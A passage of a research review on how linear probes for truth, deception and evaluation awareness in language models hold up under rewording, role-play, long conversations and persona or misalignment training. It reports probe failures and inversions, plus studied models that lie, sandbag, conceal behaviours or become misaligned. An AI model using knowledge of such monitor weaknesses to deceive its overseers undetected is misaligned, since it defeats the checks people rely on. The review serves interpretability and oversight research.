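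*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded test prompts, although the rewording reduced Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy at recognising evaluations from 57.5% to 33.8%. The probes learned from original prompts in the same dataset, so they could have used differences in subject matter that survived the rewording. The paper's steering results are stronger evidence. Adding an evaluation direction at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random vectors had no such effect. Such directions can therefore carry information that affects behaviour, even if their scores on this dataset measure it poorly.

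### Instruction pairs for deception probes

Deception probes also depend on wording. A common method places the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, then trains a probe to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B. They varied the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens, and measured each probe's AUROC on examples from three deception datasets. They repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

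| Source of variance in AUROC | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares concern which choices make a better probe when the model is fixed, so they are not comparable with Noël's 0.8%, which concerns differences between models.

The shares also depend on which layers and instructions Natarajan and colleagues included. They compared only three layers of the Gemma model, all in its middle or later part, and a wider range of layers might have accounted for a larger share. Their instructions varied widely, from small changes in phrasing to specific kinds of deception, and included seven control pairs for harmless behaviour such as joking. If the analysis included these controls, they would have increased the share due to instructions.

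Natarajan and colleagues attribute the result to the probes detecting an intention to deceive, set by the instruction, rather than the content of a statement. But the method itself gives a statement's truth little chance to affect the probe. The same statement appears under both instructions, and the probe excludes its last five tokens, so it often uses only the start of a sentence, such as "The blue whale is the". As in Noël's experiment, the two classes differ mainly in framing. The probes could therefore be detecting deceptive intent or any other effect of the instructions.

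One such effect is that a direction can track compliance, meaning whether an answer follows the instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this by asking Llama 3.3 70B simple questions and telling it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with an incorrect answer in square brackets. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually scored the incorrect answer as more honest. Probes trained on plain facts did even worse, so the problem is not unique to instruction pairs.

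Natarajan and colleagues describe a case that seems similar. They told a model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. When the model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

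### Probes for particular kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues propose replacing the universal deception probe with probes for particular threats. They took 16 kinds of deception from an existing classification, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery, and had Claude write an instruction pair for each. The probe built from the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten test datasets. Choosing the best specialised pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

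The gains varied by dataset. For lies told under pressure about known facts, a pair contrasting inconvenient truths with convenient falsehoods raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. For sandbagging, a pair about concealment raised it from 0.518 to 0.657. On a dataset in which the model tried to convince a user of something false, the standard pair already reached 0.984, and the best specialised pair reached 0.985.

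The average of 0.797 is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues used the test results to choose the best pair. A single probe chosen on separate examples averaged 0.721. Still, chance explains only part of the specialised pairs' advantage. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

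A developer would have to choose the pair in advance, so the more relevant test used new artificial datasets, each with a known kind of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 datasets, but was among the top three on only eight. Many probes also gave similar scores. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another, so the 16 kinds of deception seem to correspond to fewer directions.

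Probes trained directly on the ten test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of them. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers, but the specialised instruction pairs recovered only part of it. Choosing a suitable pair also requires knowing what kind of deception to expect.

Von Klinski and colleagues instead tried to keep probes from confusing truth with compliance. They started from simple true and false statements, added questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. The obedient answer to these questions is always false, so a probe cannot use obedience as a sign of truth. The new probe scored 1.000 on the compliance test. When true and false answers appeared under the same role-play prompt, it scored 0.976, compared with 0.885 for a similar probe trained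 without the added questions. The new training set also covered one more topic, which may account for part of the gain.

A probe can pass tests for known confusions and still fail under role-play. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's response to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and on two similar tests, one for an answer's likelihood and one for agreement with a persona's beliefs. Under the role-play prompts, its AUROC was 0.171.

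## Factuality directions over the course of a conversation

A system prompt can give a model a role, but a role can also build up over a long conversation through the user's questions and the model's earlier answers. A monitor would normally apply one frozen probe throughout the conversation. In January 2026, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a direction for factuality keeps its meaning in such conversations, mainly using Gemma 3 27B.

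The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions, then rewrite each one so the opposite answer was correct. They filtered the results by hand to keep "Yes" and "No" answers balanced. Some questions were generic, covering basic science and the model's identity. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

To test a question at a given point in a conversation, the researchers appended it as a user message and filled in the reply themselves, once with "Yes" and once with "No". They read the activation at that reply, so they could score both answers whatever the model would have said. The direction came from a regularised logistic regression trained on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether the reply was correct.

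They summarised the results with the margin between right and wrong answers. For question A, "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and question B, "Does sound need a medium to travel?", it is

$$\text{margin} = \big[s(A,\text{No}) - s(A,\text{Yes})\big] + \big[s(B,\text{Yes}) - s(B,\text{No})\big].$$

With invented scores, the margin behaves like this:

| Situation | A: No (right) | A: Yes (wrong) | B: Yes (right) | B: No (wrong) | Margin |
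|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of conversation | 2 | −3 | 3 | −2 | 10 |
| All scores 5 lower | −3 | −8 | −2 | −7 | 10 |
| Direction detects only the word "Yes" | −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Wrong answers score higher | −2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −7 |

The offset in the second row cancels, and balancing the questions also removes the preference for "Yes" in the third row. The margin grows with the number of questions, so its size is of little use for comparing question sets of different lengths.

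### Opposite day

The warm-up experiment used a scripted three-turn prompt. In the first turn, the user announced opposite day, and the reply played along by denying that it was opposite day. In the next two, the user asked example questions, and the replies said that the Fortune 500 companies were in Antarctica and that the Earth was larger than the Sun.

The announcement alone substantially shrank the gap between correct and incorrect answers to held-out science questions, and the examples then reversed it. An ethics direction trained on yes/no moral questions also reversed.

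The model's own answers also reversed, with its accuracy on general facts falling from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe may therefore have learned the expected answer instead of the facts. Lampinen and colleagues considered this plausible, so before going further they refitted the direction to rule it out. They added an opposite-day version of each generic question to the training set, still labelled by the facts. Similarly, von Klinski and colleagues added instruction-conflicting questions, and Jayabahu trained on both allies and rivals.

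### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues then applied the refitted direction to two longer conversations. One was part of an exchange about machine consciousness that Shanahan and Singler published in 2024. The other was a script by Google's Gemini in which a model explains the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither, so the researchers changed the model's name in the text and inserted the conversations as though Gemma had taken part.

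The accuracy of Gemma's own answers shows how selective the effect was:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The direction followed a similar pattern. The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Opposite day reversed answers to all kinds of questions, whereas these conversations mostly affected answers that the character in them would dispute. The drop on identity questions after the chakras conversation is consistent with this, since a model that has just called itself a god might well describe itself differently.

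The researchers selected the layer at which the probe worked best on held-out generic questions, and they included the conversation under test in that selection. This favours the finding that generic facts stay in place, though the layer-by-layer results reduce the concern. Factuality became reliably readable about a third of the way through the model, and the results were fairly consistent from there on. A monitor therefore probably could not have avoided the inversion by reading a different late layer.

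Plotting right and wrong answers separately showed that the consciousness conversation also lowered the scores of all answers somewhat. This drop would have affected a monitor with a fixed threshold, in addition to the inversion. The original direction, fitted without opposite-day examples, gave similar results in both conversations, so whatever the refit corrected was not the main cause of these inversions.

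Replaying another model's words might have been an artificial test, so the researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as Gemma's replies allowed. The representations changed in much the same way as they had in the replay. Earlier replies can apparently change a model's representations even if the model didn't generate them.

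### Changing the role while keeping the topic

These conversations changed the topic and the model's role together. To vary the role alone, Lampinen and colleagues used a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one insisting that it was conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin on consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Successive test points shared nearly all their text, so a gradual build-up of claims about consciousness can't explain the swings. Recency might explain them, because the latest message always argued for the current speaker's side.

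Explicit fiction changed the margin far less than the conversations had. In two further scripts, a user asked for a story, the model wrote one, and the researchers then tested questions related to it. A story about a civilisation living inside the Sun barely changed the margin. A story about a language model that gains consciousness and shares its name with the model under test changed it more.

A likely reason is that after a story the user is again talking to the Assistant, which wrote the false claims on request without asserting them, while after the chakras conversation the user is still talking to the character that made the claims. But each story was also a single long reply instead of many short exchanges, and two stories are too few to separate these explanations.

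Even when the content is fictional, a probe can become less accurate if the model speaks as a character from the fiction. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on instruction-conflicting questions and tested it on Gemma 3 27B with right and wrong answers under the same persona prompt. Its AUROC averaged 0.900, but was 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books and 0.820 for a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation. The researchers suggest that the training text describes these worlds so extensively that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. Questioning a character within the story about the Sun would be a good test of the role explanation, which predicts a much larger shift there than when the user questions the Assistant afterwards.

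Lampinen and colleagues also tried to undo the shift. At the end of the chakras conversation, they added a message telling the model that it had been under evaluation and asking it to report problems with its replies. In the scripted response, the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not rise above chance.

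The margin on generic questions also fell, which they had not expected, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. They suggest that criticising itself may have made the model less confident. The margin can therefore shrink while the answers stay correct, so it does not simply track the model's behaviour.

### Other models and another way to find the direction

The inversions were clear in the 27B and 12B versions of Gemma 3, though somewhat weaker in the 12B. The 4B version showed little reliable change. Larger models may adapt their representations more, or the smallest model may have made less use of a long conversation. Adarsh and colleagues found a related difference when they added passages to statements. Relevant and irrelevant passages differed mainly in how far they turned the vector between true and false responses in larger models, and in how much they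 changed its length in smaller ones.

Evidence from another model family is limited. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the factuality and ethics directions also inverted on opposite day, though with more noise. But the model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change. The Qwen result therefore replicates only the opposite-day warm-up, where a probe for the expected answer would also invert. The evidence for the topic-specific inversion of the refitted direction comes only from the Gemma 3 family.

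Lampinen and colleagues also tried the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, which looks for a direction that gives consistent answers to yes/no questions. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly without a conversation. After a long conversation, these directions often did worse than chance even on generic questions. On topic questions, they were usually above chance before the conversation and often at or below chance after it. The directions found without labels were less robust than those found with labels, so using labels did not cause the problem.

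### The steering test

Reading an activation at the answer token can't show whether it influences the answer, because the answer is already in the text. For steering, Lampinen and colleagues trained a separate direction on the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". They again used generic questions, with and without the opposite-day prompt.

Without a prior conversation, steering along this direction biased the model towards "Yes" on the chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, the same steering biased it towards "No". On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. A developer who checked only the consciousness case would have wrongly concluded that the intervention was safe to use in long contexts.

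The researchers acknowledge that this test doesn't show that the factuality direction from the earlier experiments affects answers. The steering direction comes from a different token, and on questions balanced between "Yes" and "No" answers, steering towards "Yes" gives the right answer only half the time.

The steering direction may have kept its meaning despite the reversal. If the training labels were the factually correct answers, the direction could represent "the true answer is Yes". After the chakras conversation, the model got every chakra question wrong. If it had come to contradict whatever it represented as true, strengthening that signal would produce more "No" answers. Steering under the opposite-day prompt would show whether this can happen, since the model is instructed to contradict the truth there.

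### Changed belief, role-play or the wrong label

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that the inversions mean the model came to believe the claims about chakras. A single exchange can undo much of the shift, the argument makes it swing repeatedly, and a script by another model produces it as readily as a real conversation. Their evidence supports their role-play reading better than a lasting change of belief, though it doesn't identify the mechanism. They also note that asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing.

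Sturgeon and colleagues concluded that prompting a model to play a historical figure barely changes its representation of truth. However, they placed the statements in the user's turn, whereas here the probe is applied to the model's own reply.

A third possibility is that the probe measured what the current speaker believes, not what is true. The refit rules out the expected answer as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out this one. Someone playing opposite day still knows the facts and deliberately reverses them, so in every training example the correct answer is also the one the speaker believes. These answers can differ for a sincere believer in chakras, but the training data contained no such speaker. If the refitted direction does track the speaker's beliefs, its inversion accurately reflects the role, and this explanation and the role-play one are both correct.

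A test by von Klinski and colleagues counts against this argument. Its system prompt states that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but allows the model to disagree. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on simple facts in chat format had an AUROC of 0.000 on such examples, so it always scored the answer matching the character's belief as more truthful. Adding the instruction-conflicting questions to the probe's training data raised the AUROC to 0.999, even though those questions contained no sincere believers either. However, Nora's belief is only stated in a prompt, and the model has not defended it over the course of a conversation.

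Von Klinski and colleagues' probe mostly kept working under persona prompts, while the refitted direction of Lampinen and colleagues inverted on the same model after similar training. This difference is puzzling, but the choice of token may explain part of it. Von Klinski's team read activations at the end-of-turn marker after a full sentence, while Lampinen's team read them at a bare "Yes" or "No". On Llama 3.3 70B, moving a truth probe to the end-of-turn marker was enough to raise its AUROC under role-play from 0.607 to 0.898. The questions also differed, because von Klinski's team kept only those that the Assistant answered correctly.

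Context length could also matter, but von Klinski and colleagues leave long conversations to future work. In their closest test, a new question follows 16 rounds in which false answers earn points. Their probe scored 1.000 on this test with Gemma 3 27B, but each question came with a note giving the correct answer, which the probe could have detected.

These results don't establish whether Gemma still represented the facts about chakras after the conversation. A negative margin cannot settle this, because Jayabahu's probes trained on both allies and rivals recovered the truth where the ally-trained probes had inverted. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 in the final layer of four models trained by reward, so the first set of probes was not just the second with the sign reversed. A corresponding test for Gemma would be to train a probe on topic questions asked after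 several different conversations, with the questions labeled by the facts, and then test it on a conversation about something else. Success would mean that the facts were still linearly readable and the earlier direction had missed them.

The word "factuality" is also doubtful for the consciousness questions, because philosophers disagree about whether a language model could have subjective experience, and so neither answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is an established fact. The change doesn't depend on which answer is labeled factual, since swapping the labels would reverse the margin's sign both before and after the conversation. But it shows only that the two answers changed places along the direction. The chakra questions are less contested, so the claim that a direction inverted on actual facts during a long conversation rests mostly on one scripted exchange. Lampinen and colleagues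 acknowledge that they tested few conversations. They describe their question sets as relatively large, but the model's accuracies on the consciousness questions are consistent with a set of only 22 questions.

### Related tests later in 2026

By October 2026, *Representations in Motion* (2026) had cited the result as evidence that representations reorganise as context accumulates. That citation is not a replication, and the closest new experiment, in Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026), used a different design. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, froze it, and applied it to the model's next answer after a follow-up message from the user. The probe used last-layer activations averaged over the words of the answer.

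The messages asked the question again, agreed with the model, or called the answer wrong and supplied a correct or incorrect alternative. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when a wrong answer became correct and fell when a correct answer became wrong, as a measure of truth should. But it also rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model was asked again and stayed wrong. Tran concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true.

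That conclusion fits the role-play account well, in which the direction reflects what the speaker currently stands by, but it doesn't generalise well. When Tran scored questions the probe had not seen in training, the pattern remained on Qwen2.5-7B but not on four other models. The results on Llama-3-8B gave some support once Tran removed stray text from its answers, though the rise was much smaller.

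A follow-up message could also have raised every score, whether the answer was right or wrong. Because Tran scored only the answer that the model gave, such a shift would look like growing commitment to a wrong answer. Scores fell when answers became wrong, but this doesn't rule out a shift, because those changes mostly followed a different kind of message, which proposed an incorrect answer. Comparing the scores of a right and a wrong answer at every turn would cancel any such shift.

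## Truth directions under role-play and under character training

The replayed conversations suggest that playing a role can reverse a truth probe on the topics the role disputes. In June 2026, Sturgeon and colleagues concluded almost the opposite, that a model told to play Darwin still represents truth much as it did before. They also studied models given a character through further training, and in some of those the representation of truth changed much more.

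### Two kinds of falsehood

To test whether a probe follows a character's beliefs, researchers first have to know what the character believes. Sturgeon and colleagues chose historical personas because the errors of past centuries are well documented and the model knows the modern facts. They used ten named people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude wrote 120 statements of each kind. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

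| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the probe's scores for the two false claims. If the aether claim's score rises relative to that of the claim about the Sun when the model takes on Darwin's persona, the persona has affected the scores.

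However, the aether was a serious theory, and it may also be more plausible to a model than a Sun that circles the Earth. Comparing scores before and after the model takes on the persona removes any fixed difference in plausibility, but not one that grows whenever the context is historical.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B its characters in four ways, and repeated the main tests on Qwen 3 8B:

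- A system prompt described the person's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and first-person answers covered the person's life without giving a name.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers that Claude had written in character.
- Open Character Training, a published method, started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description over its own out-of-character ones, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

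The model adopted the named identity in 100% of answers with the system prompt and 98% after fine-tuning, but only 50% with 32 biographical examples. A weak effect on the probe with the system prompt or fine-tuning therefore can't be due to the model failing to adopt the role.

For comparison, the researchers trained models on bad medical advice until they showed emergent misalignment. The Llama version gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions. Because these models weren't tied to a historical period, the researchers tested them on other falsehoods, including Holocaust denial and praise for leaders who committed atrocities.

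### How far the false claims moved

Each further-trained model got its own new truth probe, and scores from different probes have different scales. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore rescaled every score $s(x)$ using the average scores of ordinary false and true statements, $m_F$ and $m_T$:

$$z(x) = \frac{s(x) - m_F}{m_T - m_F}.$$

On this scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The lift is the rise in the average $z$ of the false claims after training, so a lift of 0.28 means their average rose by 28% of the distance from 0 to 1.

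They also tested behaviour. In one test, they put a false claim in the model's mouth and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The Llama results were:

| Training | Lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
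| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned Darwin mostly backed down. When challenged about the aether, it answered in character that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This could reflect the modesty that the researchers had written into their description of Darwin. But a general readiness to give way doesn't explain the 14%, because the fine-tuned personas defended true claims from their own period 65% of the time.

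The rows of the table are not fully comparable. The first two concern historical errors, while the third concerns atrocities. Elsewhere, the paper also gives +0.124 as a slightly different quantity, the advantage of accepted over rejected falsehoods at layer 30. That advantage was +0.201 at layer 56, where the researchers measured the misaligned model.

The 56% covers 13 categories of claim, while the +0.28 covers only the two about atrocities. The misaligned model defended false claims at high rates in every category, including simple factual errors whose lift was only 0.01. Across categories, the lift did not reliably predict how often the model defended a claim. Stubbornness under challenge is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the claim as true. (The model did defend falsehoods more often than truths, at 56% against 35%.)

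A fairer comparison used the same number of training examples for both models. With 7,049 examples, a model trained to play Ada Lovelace had a lift of +0.17 and defended its claims 3% of the time, while a misaligned model had a lift of +0.44 and defended its claims 46% of the time. With 4,000 examples, the persona model had a lower lift than the misaligned model on Llama (−0.03 versus +0.18) but a higher one on Qwen (+0.07 versus +0.03). The +0.28 in the main results also came from a model trained on 7,049 examples of bad advice, so runs of the same size can apparently differ by more than persona fine-tuning differs from character training.

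Emergent misalignment may be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a small number of aligned examples could initially erase it, and that internal signals did not consistently predict its onset. However, Sturgeon and colleagues reproduced the pattern with another dataset. After training on insecure code, Qwen 2.5 14B again showed its largest lift on denial of historical atrocities (+0.23, compared with +0.41 after training on bad medical advice).

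After persona fine-tuning, the historical errors averaged 0.43 on the calibrated scale, and truths that the persona accepted averaged 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the errors' average by 0.05, so they scored about 0.38 before the model had any persona. That was already well above the score for ordinary falsehoods, which fits the researchers' warning that the probe may partly track plausibility.

### The protection gap

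Sturgeon and colleagues also measured each persona's effect with the original model's probe, in raw score units. For each group of statements, they took the change in average score from the model without a persona. The protection gap is the change for falsehoods the persona accepts minus the change for falsehoods it rejects:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{accepted}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}.$$

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.86 with the system prompt, +0.46 with 32 biographical examples, +0.93 after fine-tuning and +0.56 after character training. It was positive for all 15 personas under the first three methods and for 14 after character training. These gaps can't be compared with the lifts because they aren't fractions of the distance from false to true.

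The word "protection" is used because nearly all statements scored lower under a persona. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the scores of rejected falsehoods by 1.88 and accepted ones by only 0.91. It lowered the scores of simple facts that are true in every period by 2.38, more than those of glaring falsehoods (1.99). A monitor with a fixed threshold would therefore flag more true statements as false under a persona, even though accepted falsehoods never scored higher than true statements.

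The share of the gap that is specific to the persona depends on the model. At layer 30 of Llama, a persona's own biography produced a gap of +0.88, other people's biographies +0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts +0.33, so most of the effect did not require the persona's own biography. On Qwen, the persona's own biography produced a gap of +1.18 and other people's biographies −0.27, which is much better evidence for an effect of the persona's own views.

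There is some evidence that the model represents truth and endorsement separately. A probe trained to separate accepted from rejected falsehoods was 95% accurate, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth probe's direction. The model evidently has a linear signal for this distinction that the truth probe hardly uses. That signal might represent "Darwin believed this" or "people once believed this".

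### Did training turn the truth direction?

Retraining the probe after persona fine-tuning gave almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.97. After emergent misalignment the cosine was about 0.58, and in two Qwen models it was 0.49 and 0.35. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already has, while emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview.

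But the 0.97 comes from layer 30 and the 0.58 from layer 56. At layer 56, the paper's averages are 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for Open Character Training. Character training therefore rotated the direction further than emergent misalignment did, although its lift was smaller. The amount of rotation is a poor measure of how far false claims have moved towards true.

The old direction is still useful after rotation. When the researchers scored the misaligned Llama with the original probe and its original calibration, the lift on denial of atrocities rose from +0.29 to +0.48, so the claims had moved along the old direction as well as the new one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers related evidence from an honesty vector, which an investigating agent was given to use on versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to conceal a behaviour.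 The agent found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 42% to 44% without steering.

The measured effect of character training can depend heavily on the choice of probe and calibration. At layer 56, accepted falsehoods gained 0.20 relative to rejected ones on the calibrated scale when measured with the new probe. The gain was only 0.04 with the original probe and its original calibration, but 0.39 with the original direction and recalculated averages for true and false statements.

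The last two figures use the same direction and the same activations, so they differ only in the distance between the true and false averages. Because the two groups of falsehoods started out nearly equal, the tenfold difference implies that ordinary true and false statements had moved about ten times closer together along the old direction. Whether the old probe could still rank them depends on how much the spread of scores within each group shrank, which the paper does not report.

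Character training also lowered the new probe's scores for modern truths that people in the persona's period would have rejected. The original probe's scores for these truths did not fall, but the models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before the training. Persona fine-tuning did not lower the new probe's scores for these truths.

Formatting adds another uncertainty because the original probe was trained on raw text but scored chat-formatted statements. At layer 56 of Llama it still ranked true statements above false ones, so the researchers conclude that the template mainly adds an offset and leaves the direction unchanged. Good ranking doesn't fully establish this, since an old probe can keep working after the best direction has rotated somewhat. The biography comparisons and the detailed score changes for Llama deserve less weight than the layer 56 results because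 they come from layer 30, one of the shallower layers where the ranking fell to chance.

### Why the replayed conversations looked different

Lampinen and colleagues found that right and wrong answers switched sides along the truth direction after a conversation about chakras. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a persona's false beliefs moved slightly toward the true side. The study by Von Klinski and colleagues falls between these two because it used short persona prompts but tested claims in the model's own replies. The table describes each team's main probe.

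| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Von Klinski and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Source of the role | Prompt, examples or training | Short prompt | Conversation |
| Place of the claim | User's turn | Model's turn | Model's turn |
| Token | Last token of a full statement | End-of-turn marker | "Yes" or "No" |
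| Training data | Plain statements | Chat statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | Yes/no questions, with and without opposite day |

The findings conflict partly because the measures differ. Sturgeon and colleagues compared one falsehood with another, while Lampinen and colleagues compared a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose, with invented scores, that taking on the Darwin persona moves the aether claim from −2 to −1, leaves the claim about the Sun at −2, and moves "Light needs no medium" from 2 to −1.5. The protection gap between the two falsehoods is a modest +1, but the margin between the true statement about light and the false aether claim falls from 4 to −0.5, which is an inversion.

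The available data show no sign of this. Under the system prompt, truths that the persona would reject did not fall significantly further than those it would accept. However, that comparison used layer 30, and the two sets covered different topics. A direct test would have paired each historical error with its denial.

Role-play results may depend on whether the statements appear in the user's turn or the model's. When a user tells a model playing Darwin about the aether, Darwin has not claimed anything, so a direction that tracks what the current speaker endorses would probably not move much. Sturgeon and colleagues say that scoring the statements in the model's turn did not significantly change their results, but the appendix they cite for this covers probe stability and gives no rescored results.

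Von Klinski and colleagues ran a stronger test, placing the same answers in the model's turn under two prompts, one for the character and one for a helpful assistant. On Llama, their new probe's AUROC was 0.976 under the character prompt and 0.978 under the assistant prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, the model in which the conversations caused inversions, it averaged 0.900 under the character prompt. Putting a claim in the model's turn under a persona prompt therefore does not reverse every truth probe.

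The Assistant character may also influence how models predict the user's turn. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found signs of the Assistant's preferences in open-weight models' predictions of the user's text. Narrow training that causes emergent misalignment weakened or reversed them.

Token position could help explain why Lampinen and colleagues' refitted probe inverted while von Klinski and colleagues' new probe did not. A bare "Yes" means nothing without the question, so its activation has to combine a claim from earlier text with the model's act of answering. A full sentence states its own claim, so the activation at its last word doesn't depend on earlier text in the same way. Nobody has compared these positions after the same conversation.

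The partial evidence is mixed. On Llama, moving a plain-text probe to the end-of-turn marker helped a great deal. On Gemma 3 27B under the characters' prompts, a plain-text probe read at the end of the statement had an AUROC of 0.823, while a version trained on chat text and read at the end-of-turn marker had only 0.668. The Gemma comparison changed the training format as well as the token, but it shows that reading at the marker does not always solve the problem. For preferences, Gilg and colleagues found that probes trained at different tokens around the start of the model's turn pointed in essentially the same direction in the middle and later layers.

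Context length alone is an unlikely cause. Three exchanges of opposite day reversed a probe, while 32 biographical exchanges produced a smaller gap at layer 56 than the system prompt did. The content of the exchanges may matter more. In the chakras conversation, the model had already argued for the claims that the researchers then tested, whereas the biographical examples described a life and did not address the disputed science. Earlier commitment to a claim is a plausible explanation, but none of the three studies isolated it.

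**Type of question.** Gemma initially answered only 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly, whereas von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the Assistant reliably got right. It may take less to reverse an answer that the model represents weakly. This is also conjecture, since neither team sorted its questions by how well the probe initially separated the answers.

**Probe training** is the explanation with the most direct support, at least for failures under a persona prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues added questions with instructions to answer wrongly to the training set, their probe's AUROC on Llama rose from 0.885 to 0.975. This happened even with the original two topics, so the extra topic in their full training set was not responsible. Jayabahu showed that a probe can invert because its training labels never separated the truth from the expected answer.

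Von Klinski and colleagues' plain-text probe had an AUROC of 0.607 under the characters' prompts, partly because of formatting. It reached only 0.766 on the same answers under the assistant's prompt, so it already did poorly on ordinary chat, and the character lowered its performance further. Neither formatting nor a lack of opposite-day examples explains the chakras result. Lampinen and colleagues trained on chat-formatted answers, and adding opposite-day examples to the training data hardly changed the inversion.

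### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could test the remaining explanations against each other in one model, and Gemma 3 27B is the natural choice. They would write claims about chakras as full sentences and as yes/no questions. They would match each false claim with its denial and with a falsehood that a believer would reject, so they could compute both the margin and the protection gap from the same data.

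They would test the claims after four contexts: nothing, a short prompt to play a believer, the original conversation, and an equally long conversation in which the user makes the same claims and the model disagrees. In each context, they would place the sentences in the user's turn and in the model's turn, and read the last word and the end-of-turn marker. For the yes/no version, they would read the answer itself. The explanations predict different patterns:

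| Suspected cause | Where an inversion should appear |
|---|---|
| The current speaker's beliefs | Only in the model's turn, after both the prompt and the original conversation |
| The model's earlier commitments | After the original conversation, but not after the prompt or the disagreement |
| Mere exposure to the claims | After both conversations |
| The bare answer token | At "Yes" or "No", but not in full sentences |

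A separate check should test whether the inversions occur because the model represents some questions weakly. If so, they should be concentrated among claims that the probe barely separated from their denials before the conversation. Every condition should also use both a frozen probe and a new one trained on other roles with factual labels, because the frozen probe could invert while the facts remained readable along another direction.

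As a first step, researchers could add full-sentence claims and their denials to the end of the existing chakras script, once in each turn, and score them with von Klinski and colleagues' probe. If the true sentences still scored higher than the false ones in the model's turn, the inversion would depend on the probe or the yes/no format. If they scored lower, the probe would have failed after a conversation, even though it withstands persona prompts.

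## Preference and trait directions under different personas

A preference probe should change its scores when the model changes persona, because a task's appeal depends on who is judging it. Whether light needs an aether does not depend on who is speaking, so a truth probe that follows Darwin's beliefs is wrong about the facts. A preference probe can fail, for example, by still reporting the Assistant's tastes after the model has taken on another persona. Gilg and colleagues tested for this failure in Gemma 3 27B and, less thoroughly, in Alibaba's much larger Qwen 3.5 122B.

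### From choices to a preference direction

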